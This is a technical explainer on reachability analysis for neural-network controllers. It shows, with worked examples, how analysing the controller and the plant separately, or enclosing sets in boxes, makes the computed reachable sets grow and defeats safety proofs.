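# Error accumulation when a neural-network controller and its plant are analysed separately

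## Neural-network controllers and the sets of states they can reach

A neural-network controller is a trained neural network that operates a physical system. It takes the system's current state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and outputs a command, such as a steering angle or motor torque. Engineers train these controllers by reinforcement learning, or to imitate a human operator or a slower conventional controller. These controllers often do well in tests, but tests cover only the situations someone tried, so a proof of safety is preferable for a system that can injure people. One way to prove safety is to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach and check that no dangerous state is in it.

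Calculating the set of reachable states must account for how the network and the physical system affect each other. One shortcut is to bound the network's commands first, then assume the physical system could receive any of them in any state. The resulting errors accumulate, so the computed set can keep growing at each step even as the real system settles down.

### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. In discrete time an update rule f describes it: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where the state x(t) is a list of numbers and u(t) is the control input. If N stands for the function that the network computes, the controller sets u(t) = N(x(t)), and plant and controller together form the closed loop

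x(t+1) = f(x(t), N(x(t))).

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the right-hand side as a single map, g(x) = f(x, N(x)). The loop then has no free input, so without noise the initial state determines all later states. The state enters the map twice, once directly and once through the network.

A small example is a plant on a line, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), controlled by a network of two neurons, N(x) = ½ max(−x, 0) − ½ max(x, 0). Each neuron uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0). The network outputs −x/2 for every x, so each step halves x.

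Most physical plants obey differential equations, dx/dt = f(x, u), whereas a network runs on a digital computer at separate instants. The usual model of the combination is sample-and-hold. At times 0, τ, 2τ and so on the controller measures the state and computes a new input, and the actuator holds that input constant until the next instant. Engineers also call this a zero-order hold, the name that *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, give a typical case: TORA, a benchmark plant in which a motor turns a rotating mass. It has four state variables and one input:

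dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), dx₃/dt = x₄, dx₄/dt = u.

A network with 300 neurons in three hidden layers supplies u once per time unit. Between updates, the four variables keep changing while u stays at the value computed from the earlier state.

Viewed only at the sampling instants, the loop is again discrete, and f is now the solution of the differential equation over one period. That solution rarely has a formula. A safety proof must also cover the motion between sampling instants, since a vehicle can hit an obstacle then too. Many controllers add some arithmetic before and after the network, which can count as part of N. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a spacecraft-docking benchmark in which the network receives positions divided by 1,000 and a tanh function limits the output thrust.

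### Reachable sets, and why they are hard to compute

Sensors are imprecise and a system may have to work from many starting points, so the analysis begins with a set X₀ of initial states. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define the reachable set at each time by a recursion:

R(0) = X₀, R(t+1) = { f(x, N(x)) : x in R(t) }.

For the small example with X₀ = [−1, 1], the reachable sets are [−½, ½], then [−¼, ¼], and so on, but few systems have reachable sets that are this easy to compute.

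With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a closed loop reaches a given set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this even for a plant whose new state is simply the control input, f(x, u) = u. The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The three numbers passing through it encode the state of a two-counter machine, a primitive computer with a program line number and two counters that it can raise, lower or test for zero. One pass through the network carries out one instruction. The loop reaches the target set exactly when the program arrives at its STOP line, and by a classical result no algorithm can predict this for every program. The proof needs only one starting state, so shrinking X₀ does not make the problem decidable.

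Practical analyses fix a horizon, perhaps twenty control steps. This makes the question decidable for ReLU networks with simple enough plants, though the worst case still takes a lot of computation. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks only four neurons wide whose output becomes their next input, and ask whether such a loop can get from a starting box to a target box within T steps. The problem is NP-complete if T is written in unary, where the length of the problem statement grows in proportion to T. If T is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Keeping the network narrow therefore doesn't make the problem easy, and the difficulty grows with the number of steps. These are worst-case results, and a controller trained to bring a plant to rest may be much easier to analyse.

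The sets of states reachable over a few steps can be calculated exactly for ReLU networks. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the network maps a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, to a finite union of polyhedra, and a linear plant preserves that form. Each neuron whose input can take either sign over the set may split the calculation into two cases. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the complexity of its exact sets grows in proportion to the total number of such neurons, which depends on the size of the initial set, the size of the network and the number of time steps. Nonlinear plants bend the flat faces, so this exact method does not work for them.

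### Proving safety with a set that is too large

The solution is to compute an overapproximation, a set R̂(t) that contains all of R(t) and possibly other states. If R̂(t) does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does R(t), so the system is safe at time t. Similarly, if the last computed set lies entirely inside the goal, the system is guaranteed to reach the goal. In continuous time, the overapproximation is a flowpipe, a sequence of sets that each contain every state the plant can pass through during a short time interval.

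A computed set that contains every reachable state can prove a system safe, but it can't prove it unsafe. Suppose that in the small example every state with x ≥ 1.2 is unsafe. After one step the true set is [−½, ½]. A computed set of [−0.9, 0.9] is nearly twice as wide as necessary but still proves the step safe. A computed set of [−1.5, 1.5] overlaps the unsafe region, but this doesn't prove the step unsafe, because the loop may never be able to reach the states between 1.2 and 1.5, as is the case here. Proving the system unsafe requires a real trajectory that enters the unsafe region. The network verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues present, therefore returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It returns "falsified" only when a search has found a concrete counterexample, and "unknown" when it runs out of time without finding a proof or a counterexample. Simulation can find an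 unsafe trajectory but can't prove that none exists.

So the looseness of R̂(t) never makes a safety proof wrong, but it can make the method fail to prove that a safe system is safe. The number of such failures rises with the horizon if the excess in each set carries over to the next.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Computing with sets requires an arithmetic for sets. The simplest is interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore formalised in the 1960s. It replaces each number by a lower and an upper bound and defines every operation so that the result contains all possible values. The rules for addition and subtraction are

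[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] and [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

Now let x lie in [−1, 1] and evaluate x − x:

[−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2].

The correct value of x − x is 0. But the subtraction rule is applied to two intervals without the information that both represent the same quantity, so it has to allow for the first x being 1 while the second is −1. This is called the dependency problem, and it can arise whenever a variable occurs more than once in an expression.

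Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) give a less artificial example in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*. For x in [3, 5], the product x(10 − x) ranges over [21, 25], but interval arithmetic computes [3, 5] · [5, 7] = [15, 35], which is five times as wide as the true range. Reducing the input to [3.9, 4.1] narrows both intervals, but the computed one is still five times as wide. In a chain of operations, these overestimation factors tend to multiply. Stolfi and de Figueiredo also plot a function whose iterates quickly converge to about 0.559, while interval evaluation of the same iteration diverges.

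Rewriting the expression sometimes solves this problem. The product above equals 25 − (x − 5)², where x occurs once, and interval arithmetic then returns exactly [21, 25]. *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (2022) lists methods for cases where such rewriting is impossible, including affine arithmetic, Taylor models and splitting the input into small pieces. These methods are clearly useful for neural networks, since every input feeds many neurons whose outputs are combined in the next layer. They are also useful for the closed loop as a whole, because x occurs twice in f(x, N(x)).

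### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

How much of the dependency a calculation preserves depends on the kind of set it passes from one operation to the next. The product x(10 − x) illustrates the differences between kinds of set if we treat x and 10 − x as two variables, y and z.

A box stores one interval for each variable, here y in [3, 5] and z in [5, 7]. It does not record how the variables are related. The box contains the point (5, 7), whose product is 35, even though z is always 5 when y is 5.

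A zonotope stores a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with every weight free to range over [−1, 1]. The example needs only one weight e, with y = 4 + e and z = 6 − e. The shared weight ties the variables together, so the set is a line segment instead of a square, and y − y is exactly 0. Affine arithmetic is the corresponding way of calculating, and it is exact for linear operations. Multiplying y by z gives 24 + 2e − e², but a zonotope cannot represent the squared term. The standard remedy is to replace −e² with a new, independent weight e′, which gives 24 + 2e + e′ and the range [21, 27]. This is 1.5 times the true width, compared with five times for the box. On the smaller input [3.9, 4.1], the same steps give [23.79, 24.21], which is only 1.05 times the true width. Unlike with intervals, the relative excess shrinks as the input range narrows.

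Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed the arithmetic for Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an error interval, and it encloses a function h over a region if, for every x in the region, h(x) lies in the polynomial's value at x plus the interval. The polynomial 24 + 2e − e² with the error interval [0, 0] represents the product exactly, including its curvature. Adding two Taylor models means adding their polynomials and their intervals. Multiplication raises the degree, and *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) describes the usual treatment, which moves terms above a chosen degree into the error interval. These terms lose their connection to the variables, so the dependency problem returns on a smaller scale. Bounding a Taylor model's range is also difficult, because finding tight bounds on the range of a polynomial is NP-complete,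 as *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) notes. Software therefore uses heuristics. For the polynomial above, a term-by-term interval estimate gives [21, 26].

In a control problem, the polynomial's variables can be the coordinates of the initial state. A Taylor model of the state at a later time then maps each initial state to the later state it leads to, up to the error interval, whereas a box only bounds where the later states lie.

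### Two kinds of tools and the obvious way to combine them

Much of the software for checking neural networks was developed for networks in isolation, for example image classifiers whose output label should stay the same when a few pixels change. Given a network and a region of inputs, such a tool returns an interval that contains every possible output, or a proof that the output meets some condition. Dutta and colleagues use Sherlock, which combines exact optimisation with a fast local search to find the largest and smallest output. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on the output and splits the input region wherever the bounds are too loose. Neither calculation uses a model of the plant.

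Reachability tools for differential equations have a longer history and the opposite limitation, since in their original form they could not handle neural networks. Flow\*, which works with Taylor models, and CORA, which offers several set representations, take an equation, a set of initial states and a time span. They can also accept an input known only by its range, and they return a flowpipe that is valid for every input in that range.

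The two tools fit together with almost no new work. Start with a set X that contains all the possible states at a sampling instant. The network tool computes a range U that contains N(x) for every x in X. The reachability tool then computes a flowpipe from X that covers every constant input in U, and the end of that flowpipe becomes the next X. Since the true state lies in X and the true command lies in U, the true trajectory lies in the flowpipe, and repeating the argument covers the whole horizon. Wang and colleagues consider the approach attractive because nobody has to invent a method from scratch, the proof of correctness follows from those of the parts, and well-engineered tools often do well on simple cases.

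Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, trace the idea to 2018 work by Weiming Xiang and others, who enclosed the outputs of a ReLU network in a box that an external reachability tool could take as its input range. Verisig, another early method, also used an existing reachability tool, Flow\*, but gave it the whole loop. It could do this because the sigmoid, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, satisfies a simple differential equation, which allows the network to be rewritten as a system of differential equations. Both methods often produced sets far larger than the true ones. In the chained version, the range U does not show which state produces which command, so the analysis allows the plant to combine any state in X with any command in U.

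## Why bounding the controller's outputs first makes the sets grow

When the analysis pairs states with commands that they never trigger, each computed set gains states that the real system can't reach. The next step starts from that enlarged set, over which the controller's output range is also wider. The analysis then applies a wider range of commands to a wider range of states, so the excess compounds.

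### The separate procedure

The chained procedure described above is a form of separate analysis. In discrete time it starts with X̂(0) = X₀ and repeats two steps:

1. Compute an output range U(t) that contains N(x) for every x in X̂(t).
2. Compute a set X̂(t+1) that contains f(x, u) for every x in X̂(t) and every u in U(t).

*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) gives pseudocode for the continuous-time version of this loop, and Wang and colleagues use almost the same pseudocode for POLAR-Express. Both tools still analyse the controller and plant jointly, because their U(t) is a Taylor model, whose polynomial part expresses the command in terms of the state. The analysis is separate only if U(t) is a plain set of commands, such as an interval.

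The example from the previous section, with x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), N(x) = −x/2 and X₀ = [−1, 1], shows what goes wrong with a plain set. The output range [−½, ½] is exact. The pairs (x, u) that can occur form a line segment from (−1, ½) to (1, −½), but step 2 uses the whole rectangle around it. That rectangle includes (1, ½), which would move the plant to 1.5, even though the controller outputs ½ only when x = −1. The computed set is therefore [−1.5, 1.5], while the true one is [−½, ½]. The next output range is [−¾, ¾], and the next computed set is [−2.25, 2.25].

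*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) states this assumption explicitly. The method divides the state space into cells, bounds the network's actions in each cell, and then assumes the network can output any action within those bounds at any point in the cell.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, say that this approach essentially treats the controller as an adversary. The computed sets have to cover every sequence of commands from U(0), U(1) and so on, including the most harmful one. In the small example, the most harmful commands come from a controller that outputs +x/2, which is the real controller with its sign reversed. A safety proof by separate analysis would therefore also apply to this reversed controller and to every other controller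 with the same output ranges. Reversing a controller that holds an unstable plant at rest usually drives the plant away from rest, so no such proof can exist over a long enough horizon.

### A plant with one state variable

The growth rate is easy to calculate for a linear plant with one state variable, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), and a controller u = −kx with k > 0. Suppose the current set is [−r, r].

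The controller's exact output range over this set is [−kr, kr]. The term a·x ranges over [−|a|r, |a|r], and b·u ranges over [−|b|kr, |b|kr]. Separate analysis lets x and u vary independently, so both terms can take their largest values at once. The new radius is

(|a| + |b|k) · r.

Joint analysis substitutes u = −kx before computing the set. The next state is then (a − bk)x, and the new radius is

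|a − bk| · r.

These factors apply again at every step. With a = 1.1, b = 1 and k = 0.6, separate analysis multiplies the radius by 1.7 and joint analysis multiplies it by 0.5. Without a controller, the radius would grow by a factor of 1.1. From a starting radius of 0.1, the results are:

| Step | Separate analysis | Joint analysis | Plant without a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
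| 1 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.025 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.0031 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 20.2 | 0.0001 | 0.259 |

Joint analysis is exact here, so after ten steps separate analysis overestimates the radius by a factor of about 206,000. The radius it computes is also 78 times that of the plant without a controller. If every state with |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe, separate analysis fails to prove safety from step 5 onwards, whereas the plant without a controller would not reach an unsafe state until step 25.

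The output range in this calculation is exact at every step. When x ranges over [−r, r], the controller's outputs fill [−0.6r, 0.6r], so a better network verifier would return the same interval and the table would not change. The error arises afterwards, when the plant analysis uses this interval without the rule that connects each output to x.

Separate analysis is exact when a and bk have opposite signs, because the controller then reinforces the plant's own motion and |a − bk| equals |a| + |b|k. If they have the same sign, the controller works against that motion, and the separate factor exceeds the joint one by twice the smaller of |a| and |b|k. Most controllers that engineers want to verify work against the plant's motion in this way. With k = 1.1, for example, the controller cancels the motion completely and the true set shrinks to a single point in one step, while the separate factor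 rises to 2.2.

Starting from a smaller set helps little, because the set grows by the same factor at each step. Halving the initial radius gives only 1.3 more steps before the set reaches any given size, and making it 1,000 times smaller gives 13.

Running the controller more often doesn't help either. Suppose the plant obeys dx/dt = αx + βu and the controller updates u = −kx every τ time units. For small τ, a is about 1 + ατ and b is about βτ, so the separate factor is about 1 + (α + |β|k)τ per update. A smaller τ brings the factor closer to 1, but the number of updates in a fixed time T grows as 1/τ. The total growth approaches exp((α + |β|k)T), whereas the true set changes by a factor of exp((α − βk)T).

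### Several state variables

With several state variables, A, B and K are matrices, and the system is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) with u = Kx, where K now includes the minus sign. Let the current set be a box centred on zero, with half-widths given by the vector r. For any matrix M, let |M| be the matrix of its entries' absolute values. The smallest box that contains Mx for every x in the current box has half-widths |M|r, since each coordinate of Mx is largest when every term in its sum has the same sign.

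In separate analysis the commands fill a box with half-widths |K|r, and the plant turns the two boxes into one with half-widths

(|A| + |B||K|) r.

Joint analysis adds the matrices before taking absolute values, which gives

|A + BK| r.

Each entry of the second matrix is at most the corresponding entry of the first, because |A + BK| ≤ |A| + |BK| ≤ |A| + |B||K|. The first inequality reflects the loss from separating the plant and the controller. The second reflects the loss from putting several commands in a box, which discards the links between them. With a single command, |BK| equals |B||K|, so only the first loss remains.

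Jafarpour and colleagues use a double integrator, a mass that moves along a line under a force, as one of their benchmarks. Its matrices are A = [1 1; 0 1] and B = [0.5; 1]. With the controller K = [−0.4 −1], the true loop shrinks the state by a factor of about 0.45 per step on average. In separate analysis, the half-widths eventually grow by a factor of 2.47 per step, the largest eigenvalue of |A| + |B||K|. In joint analysis with boxes, the corresponding factor is the largest eigenvalue of |A + BK|, which is exactly 1. Joint analysis therefore stops the growth here but misses the shrinking, because a box fits the true set poorly.

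Separate analysis can fail even if the plant is stable without a controller. Jafarpour and colleagues give an example in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

The plant returns to zero even with u = 0, and the controller is meant to speed this up. The aim is to find a box, |x₁| ≤ ξ₁ and |x₂| ≤ ξ₂, that no trajectory can leave, since it would bound the state for all time. Bounding the controller's outputs separately gives no such box. At the edge point (0, ξ₂) the controller's actual command is −3ξ₂, but its output range also contains +3ξ₂, the command for the opposite point. Using +3ξ₂ gives dx₂/dt = −2ξ₂ + 3ξ₂ = ξ₂, which is positive, so the computed trajectory leaves the box, whatever its size. Substituting the controller into the plant's equations instead gives dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − 5x₂, and no trajectory can leave the box as long as ξ₁/ξ₂ is between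 ½ and 5/2.

As a compromise, they also compute a separate output range on each edge of the box. On the edge x₂ = ξ₂, the command is −3ξ₂ − 3x₁, and only x₁ varies. This method keeps part of the link between state and command, and it proves the result for ratios between ½ and 5/4.

### Why separate analysis can't show that a controller stabilises an unstable plant

The calculations above use boxes, and a more flexible shape might seem to offer a way out. For an unstable linear plant, no shape does. Whatever sets an analysis uses, step 2 requires X̂(t+1) to contain Ax + Bu for every x in X̂(t) and every u in U(t). Pick any one command u\*(t) from U(t) at each step. The computed set must contain the result of applying that single command to every state:

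X̂(t+1) ⊇ A X̂(t) + B u\*(t).

The term Bu\*(t) is the same for all states, so it moves the set without changing its size or shape. Starting from X̂(0) = X₀ and repeating the argument gives

X̂(t) ⊇ Aᵗ X₀ + c(t), where c(0) = 0 and c(t+1) = A c(t) + B u\*(t).

Aᵗ X₀ is the set that the plant would reach from X₀ with no control input. The computed set therefore contains a shifted copy of this set and is at least as wide in every direction.

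Suppose that A has a real eigenvalue λ with |λ| > 1, and let w be a row vector with wA = λw. The width of Aᵗ X₀ in the direction of w is |λ|ᵗ times that of X₀, so the computed sets grow without limit unless X₀ has zero width in that direction. The same is true for complex eigenvalues with |λ| > 1. Separate analysis therefore can't show that a controller brings every trajectory to zero, even if it does.

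The argument holds however wide U(t) is. Even if the output range were a single command, the analysis would apply that command to every state, and a common command can't bring two diverging states back together. Keeping a Taylor model of the state doesn't help if u enters it as a new, independent variable. The argument assumes that one output range is used for the whole set, so it does not cover methods that split the set and give each piece its own range. It also does not rule out proofs over short horizons, before the sets have grown too large.

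In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) try to bound a system's state for all time while an attacker continually disturbs it. They look for limits ū and ȳ such that the network's output stays within ū whenever its input stays within ȳ, and the plant keeps that input within ȳ under any commands within ū. This method analyses the network and the plant separately over an infinite horizon, and their theorem applies only to plants that are stable without control.

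An older condition requires the plant's gain times the network's gain to be below 1. In the one-variable example, the plant's gain is |b|/(1 − |a|), the largest total effect that commands of magnitude at most 1 can have on the state. Multiplying this by the network's gain k and requiring the result to be below 1 gives |a| + |b|k < 1, which is also the condition for the separately computed sets to shrink. No value of k can satisfy it when |a| ≥ 1.

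For unstable plants, Wang, Weng and Daniel split the network into a linear part K₀y, where y is the measurement it receives, and a remainder. They move the linear part into the plant, check that the new plant is stable, and bound only the remainder separately. Suppose the controller in the one-variable example is −0.6x plus an error of at most 0.05|x|. Treating its whole output as a free input would multiply the radius by up to 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 1.75 per step. Moving −0.6x into the plant first reduces that factor to at most |1.1 − 0.6| + 0.05 = 0.55.

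The test case is a pole balanced on a cart, which is unstable without control. Moving the linear part into the plant made it possible to prove a limit on the pole's angle under disturbances up to 5.3 times as large as the older condition allowed. Good output bounds are useful here only because analysing the linear part together with the plant had already made the plant stable.

### Nonlinear plants and controllers

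A similar calculation works for nonlinear systems if we replace the coefficients with Lipschitz constants, which limit how far apart a function can move two nearby inputs. Suppose that for all states x, y and commands u, v in the region of interest

‖f(x, u) − f(y, v)‖ ≤ Lₓ‖x − y‖ + Lᵤ‖u − v‖ and ‖N(x) − N(y)‖ ≤ L_N‖x − y‖.

Let d be the diameter of the current set, the largest distance between two of its points. Any two outputs of the controller over that set differ by at most L_N d. If U(t) contains only those outputs and step 2 adds nothing further, the next set has a diameter of at most

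(Lₓ + Lᵤ L_N) d.

The true set's diameter grows by at most a factor of L_g, the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop map g(x) = f(x, N(x)). L_g is at most Lₓ + LᵤL_N, and it can be much smaller when the controller counteracts the plant. In the one-variable example, L_g is 0.5 and Lₓ + LᵤL_N is 1.7.

Unlike the linear factors, these are upper limits, so the computed sets may grow more slowly. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that a network's exact output range is never wider than its Lipschitz constant allows, with width measured by the largest coordinate. The range may be much narrower, for instance where a controller has reached its maximum command and no longer responds to the state.

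The lower bound from the unstable-plant argument also applies here. For any command u\* in U(t), X̂(t+1) contains f(x, u\*) for every x in X̂(t). If applying the same command to any two states multiplies the distance between them by at least m > 1, the diameter of X̂(t) is at least mᵗ times that of X₀.

Substituting the controller into a nonlinear plant is harder than adding two matrices, and the approximations it requires can offset part of the improvement. Jafarpour and colleagues compare several methods on a four-variable model of a bicycle steered around a circular obstacle by a network. Separate analysis was the fastest but had low accuracy. A joint method based on linear bounds was more accurate over short horizons but lost accuracy over longer ones, which they attribute to worsening bounds on the plant's derivatives. Computing those bounds more carefully made the method considerably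 more accurate, with little effect on running time. This problem doesn't arise for linear plants, for which they prove that the joint method's box always lies inside the box from their edge-by-edge compromise.

### The TORA experiment

Dutta and colleagues tested both approaches on TORA, the rotating-mass benchmark, with its 300-neuron controller. The controller should bring all four state variables to zero. The initial set was a box with sides of only 0.01:

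x₁ in [0.6, 0.61], x₂ in [−0.7, −0.69], x₃ in [−0.4, −0.39], x₄ in [0.59, 0.6].

The goal was to compute sets covering 20 control steps. The first method passed Sherlock's output ranges to Flow\* and failed after two steps, when the overestimation became too large for Flow\* to continue. The second method also used Flow\*, but described the network's output by a polynomial in the state plus an error interval. It continued past 20 steps, and the sets stayed close to simulated trajectories. With each side of the initial box ten times as long and a small disturbance added, it still covered 20 steps, in 37 seconds on a laptop.

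The output ranges are unlikely to have caused the failure. This network uses only ReLUs, and Huang and colleagues describe the range calculation by Sherlock's developers as exact for such networks.

The polynomial that Dutta and colleagues fitted to the network on the wider box helps explain why the breakdown is so fast. Its linear coefficients are 1.01, 0.54, −0.69 and −2.1 for x₁ to x₄, and its quadratic terms are tiny. Since dx₄/dt = u and the controller holds u for one time unit, each control step replaces x₄ by x₄ + u. The x₄ coefficient alone would multiply the width of x₄ at each step by 1 + 2.1 = 3.1 under separate analysis and by |1 − 2.1| = 1.1 under joint analysis. A rough estimate with all four coefficients, ignoring the weak sine term in the plant, puts the width of x₄ under separate analysis at 0.053 after one step and about 0.21 after two. Under joint analysis, it is about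 0.033 after each step. A fourfold increase per step would soon overwhelm any reachability tool, though these figures are only indicative because the network's slopes will change as the state moves.

A version of the unstable-plant argument also applies to TORA. In each of its four equations, the variable's rate of change does not depend on the variable itself. By a standard theorem, the plant's motion under a fixed command therefore preserves the volume of any set of states. The volume of a separately computed set can never fall below that of the initial box, so separate analysis cannot show the states converging to zero, whatever tool or set shape is used.

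The combination of Flow\* and Sherlock failed not only on TORA but on all ten benchmarks for which Dutta and colleagues report running times. These have two to four state variables and networks of 56 to 500 neurons. The polynomial method handled all ten, but the group warns that the method's errors can also explode if trajectories move apart before they converge.

Wang and colleagues later found a similar result with a different network tool. They combined α,β-CROWN with Flow\* as a baseline for POLAR-Express and ran both on 30 verification tasks. The baseline proved none of the properties, showed that two were false, and left 28 undecided, while POLAR-Express settled all 30. They note that the baseline's sets became very large even where its output bounds were relatively tight. Large sets also slow down the later steps. On a quadrotor task, the baseline ran for 10,854 seconds without an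 answer, while POLAR-Express finished in 13 seconds. Wang and colleagues developed POLAR-Express themselves, and the two methods differ in more than one respect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of separation. It does agree with the derivation, in which the sets grow even when the output ranges are exact.

TORA is no longer a hard problem. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify a discrete-time version over 20 steps in 0.7 seconds with a tool that analyses the network and the plant together. Their comparison includes two tools that they describe as analysing the network and the dynamics separately. Of these, immrax took 6.1 seconds and CROWN-Reach reached no conclusion. Their description covers any tool that uses different methods for the two parts. Such a tool can still give the plant analysis more than the controller's output range. For example,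 Jafarpour and colleagues use linear bounds.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the 2019 failure to the wrapping effect, the growth that comes from enclosing each set in a simpler shape. Huang and colleagues cite the same group's work as evidence that intervals fail to capture the dependencies between state variables. The one-variable example supports the second explanation, because intervals describe its sets exactly and the radius still grows by a factor of 1.7 per step. Both effects can occur in TORA's four dimensions, and replacing the output range with a polynomial may have reduced both.

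## Growth from set shapes and from converting between them

The wrapping effect can make computed sets grow even in a system without a controller. A program stores sets in a limited range of shapes, such as boxes, so after each step it must enclose the new set in one of those shapes, which can add states the system cannot reach. The next step carries these extra states forward with the real ones, and enclosing the result can add more. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* (Kühn, 1998) dates the first observations of the effect to the early 1960s, when interval methods were new. By 1965 Moore was changing coordinates during the computation to slow the growth.

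Papers on neural networks use the term "wrapping" more widely. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) applies it to intervals that widen from layer to layer inside a network. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) applies it to the error that builds up when two tools pass sets back and forth. This has some logic, because *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) treats dependence as the general problem and wrapping as the special case that long chains of operations produce. Separating the controller from the plant, enclosing sets in boxes and converting between representations all discard relations between variables, but they discard different ones, so a method can repair one of these losses and leave the others.

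### A square that turns

Suppose each step of a system with two state variables rotates every state by 45 degrees about the origin. The initial set is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). After one step, its corners lie on the axes at a distance of √2 from the origin, so the smallest axis-aligned box around it has a half-width of √2 instead of 1. The second step rotates this larger box, and the next enclosing box has a half-width of 2, although the true set is the original square again. After eight steps, every state is back where it began, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the true set and has 256 times its area.

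For a turn by an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, the box widens by a factor of cos α + sin α per step. Smaller steps make the total worse:

| Steps in a full turn | Angle per step | Growth per step | Growth over a full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.414 | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.307 | 72 |
| 36 | 10° | 1.158 | 199 |
| 360 | 1° | 1.017 | 480 |

As the steps shrink, the growth factor over a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535. Quarter turns cause no growth, because they map an upright square onto itself.

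This growth can matter even when the initial set is a single point. In *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, Rump (1999) starts the same 45-degree rotation from a point, so the only uncertainty comes from rounding. A hundred turns multiply the first rounding error by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. In double-precision arithmetic, an error near 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 0.1.

### Joint analysis of a single step does not prevent it

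The rotating system has no control input, so its growth can't come from a lost link between state and command. For the one-variable plant in the previous section, the lost link was the only cause of growth. Most real loops have several state variables and a controller, so both effects can occur together.

A general criterion follows from *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022), which compares ways of limiting the growth. An iteration x(t+1) = Ax(t) + b converges if every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1, but it may still diverge when computed with intervals if |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries, has an eigenvalue above 1. For a linear closed loop, the matrix to test is A + BK, which already combines the plant and the controller.

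The double integrator from the previous section is a borderline case, since the largest eigenvalue of |A + BK| was exactly 1. Halving the controller's gains to K = [−0.2 −0.5] gives

A + BK = [0.9 0.75; −0.2 0.5].

The real loop shrinks the state by a factor of about 0.77 per step on average. Joint analysis computes the tightest possible box at each step, yet its boxes eventually grow by a factor of 1.14 per step, doubling in size about every five steps. With separate analysis, the factor is 1.84. Keeping the link between state and command removes most of the growth here, but the remaining growth still rules out a proof over a long horizon.

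The same thing happens with nonlinear plants. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, describe a joint analysis that encodes the network and piecewise linear bounds on the plant as constraints in a single optimisation problem, then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable, which together define a box. They report that the method accumulates large errors quickly when it computes each set only from the one before. They therefore compute several steps in one calculation, so that the method encloses sets in boxes less often.

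### Better shapes

Another remedy is to use a shape that fits the set more closely. Rudolf Lohner's program AWA, which computes guaranteed bounds for differential equations, uses boxes whose axes can turn. At each step it factors the system's matrix into a rotation Q and a triangular matrix R, and aligns the next box with Q. For the turning square, the motion is entirely rotation, so the box turns with the set and doesn't grow. Kühn finds this method very effective for pure rotations. On typical problems its overestimation grows linearly with the number of steps, but Kühn gives a simple example in which it grows exponentially.

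Zonotopes handle any linear map exactly, because the map can act on the centre and on each vector separately. They would prevent wrapping entirely if each step were only a linear map. But disturbances, rounding and the curvature of a nonlinear plant add new vectors at every step. After n steps the zonotope needs storage proportional to n, and Kühn puts the total computation at order n². Practical tools therefore replace some of the vectors with a box from time to time, which reintroduces wrapping.

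How fast the overestimation grows depends on which vectors the program boxes. Kühn points out that if the program keeps two groups of vectors and always boxes the smaller one, it boxes each group about every second step, and the exponential growth returns. Kühn's method instead keeps boxing the same small group until it becomes as large as the other, then boxes everything and starts again, so it only occasionally boxes the large group, where boxing adds the most overestimation. With m groups handled this way, the overestimation after n steps is at most proportional to exp(c·n^(1/m)), provided that the new errors and the products of the system's matrices stay bounded. Typical values of m are between 3 and 15.

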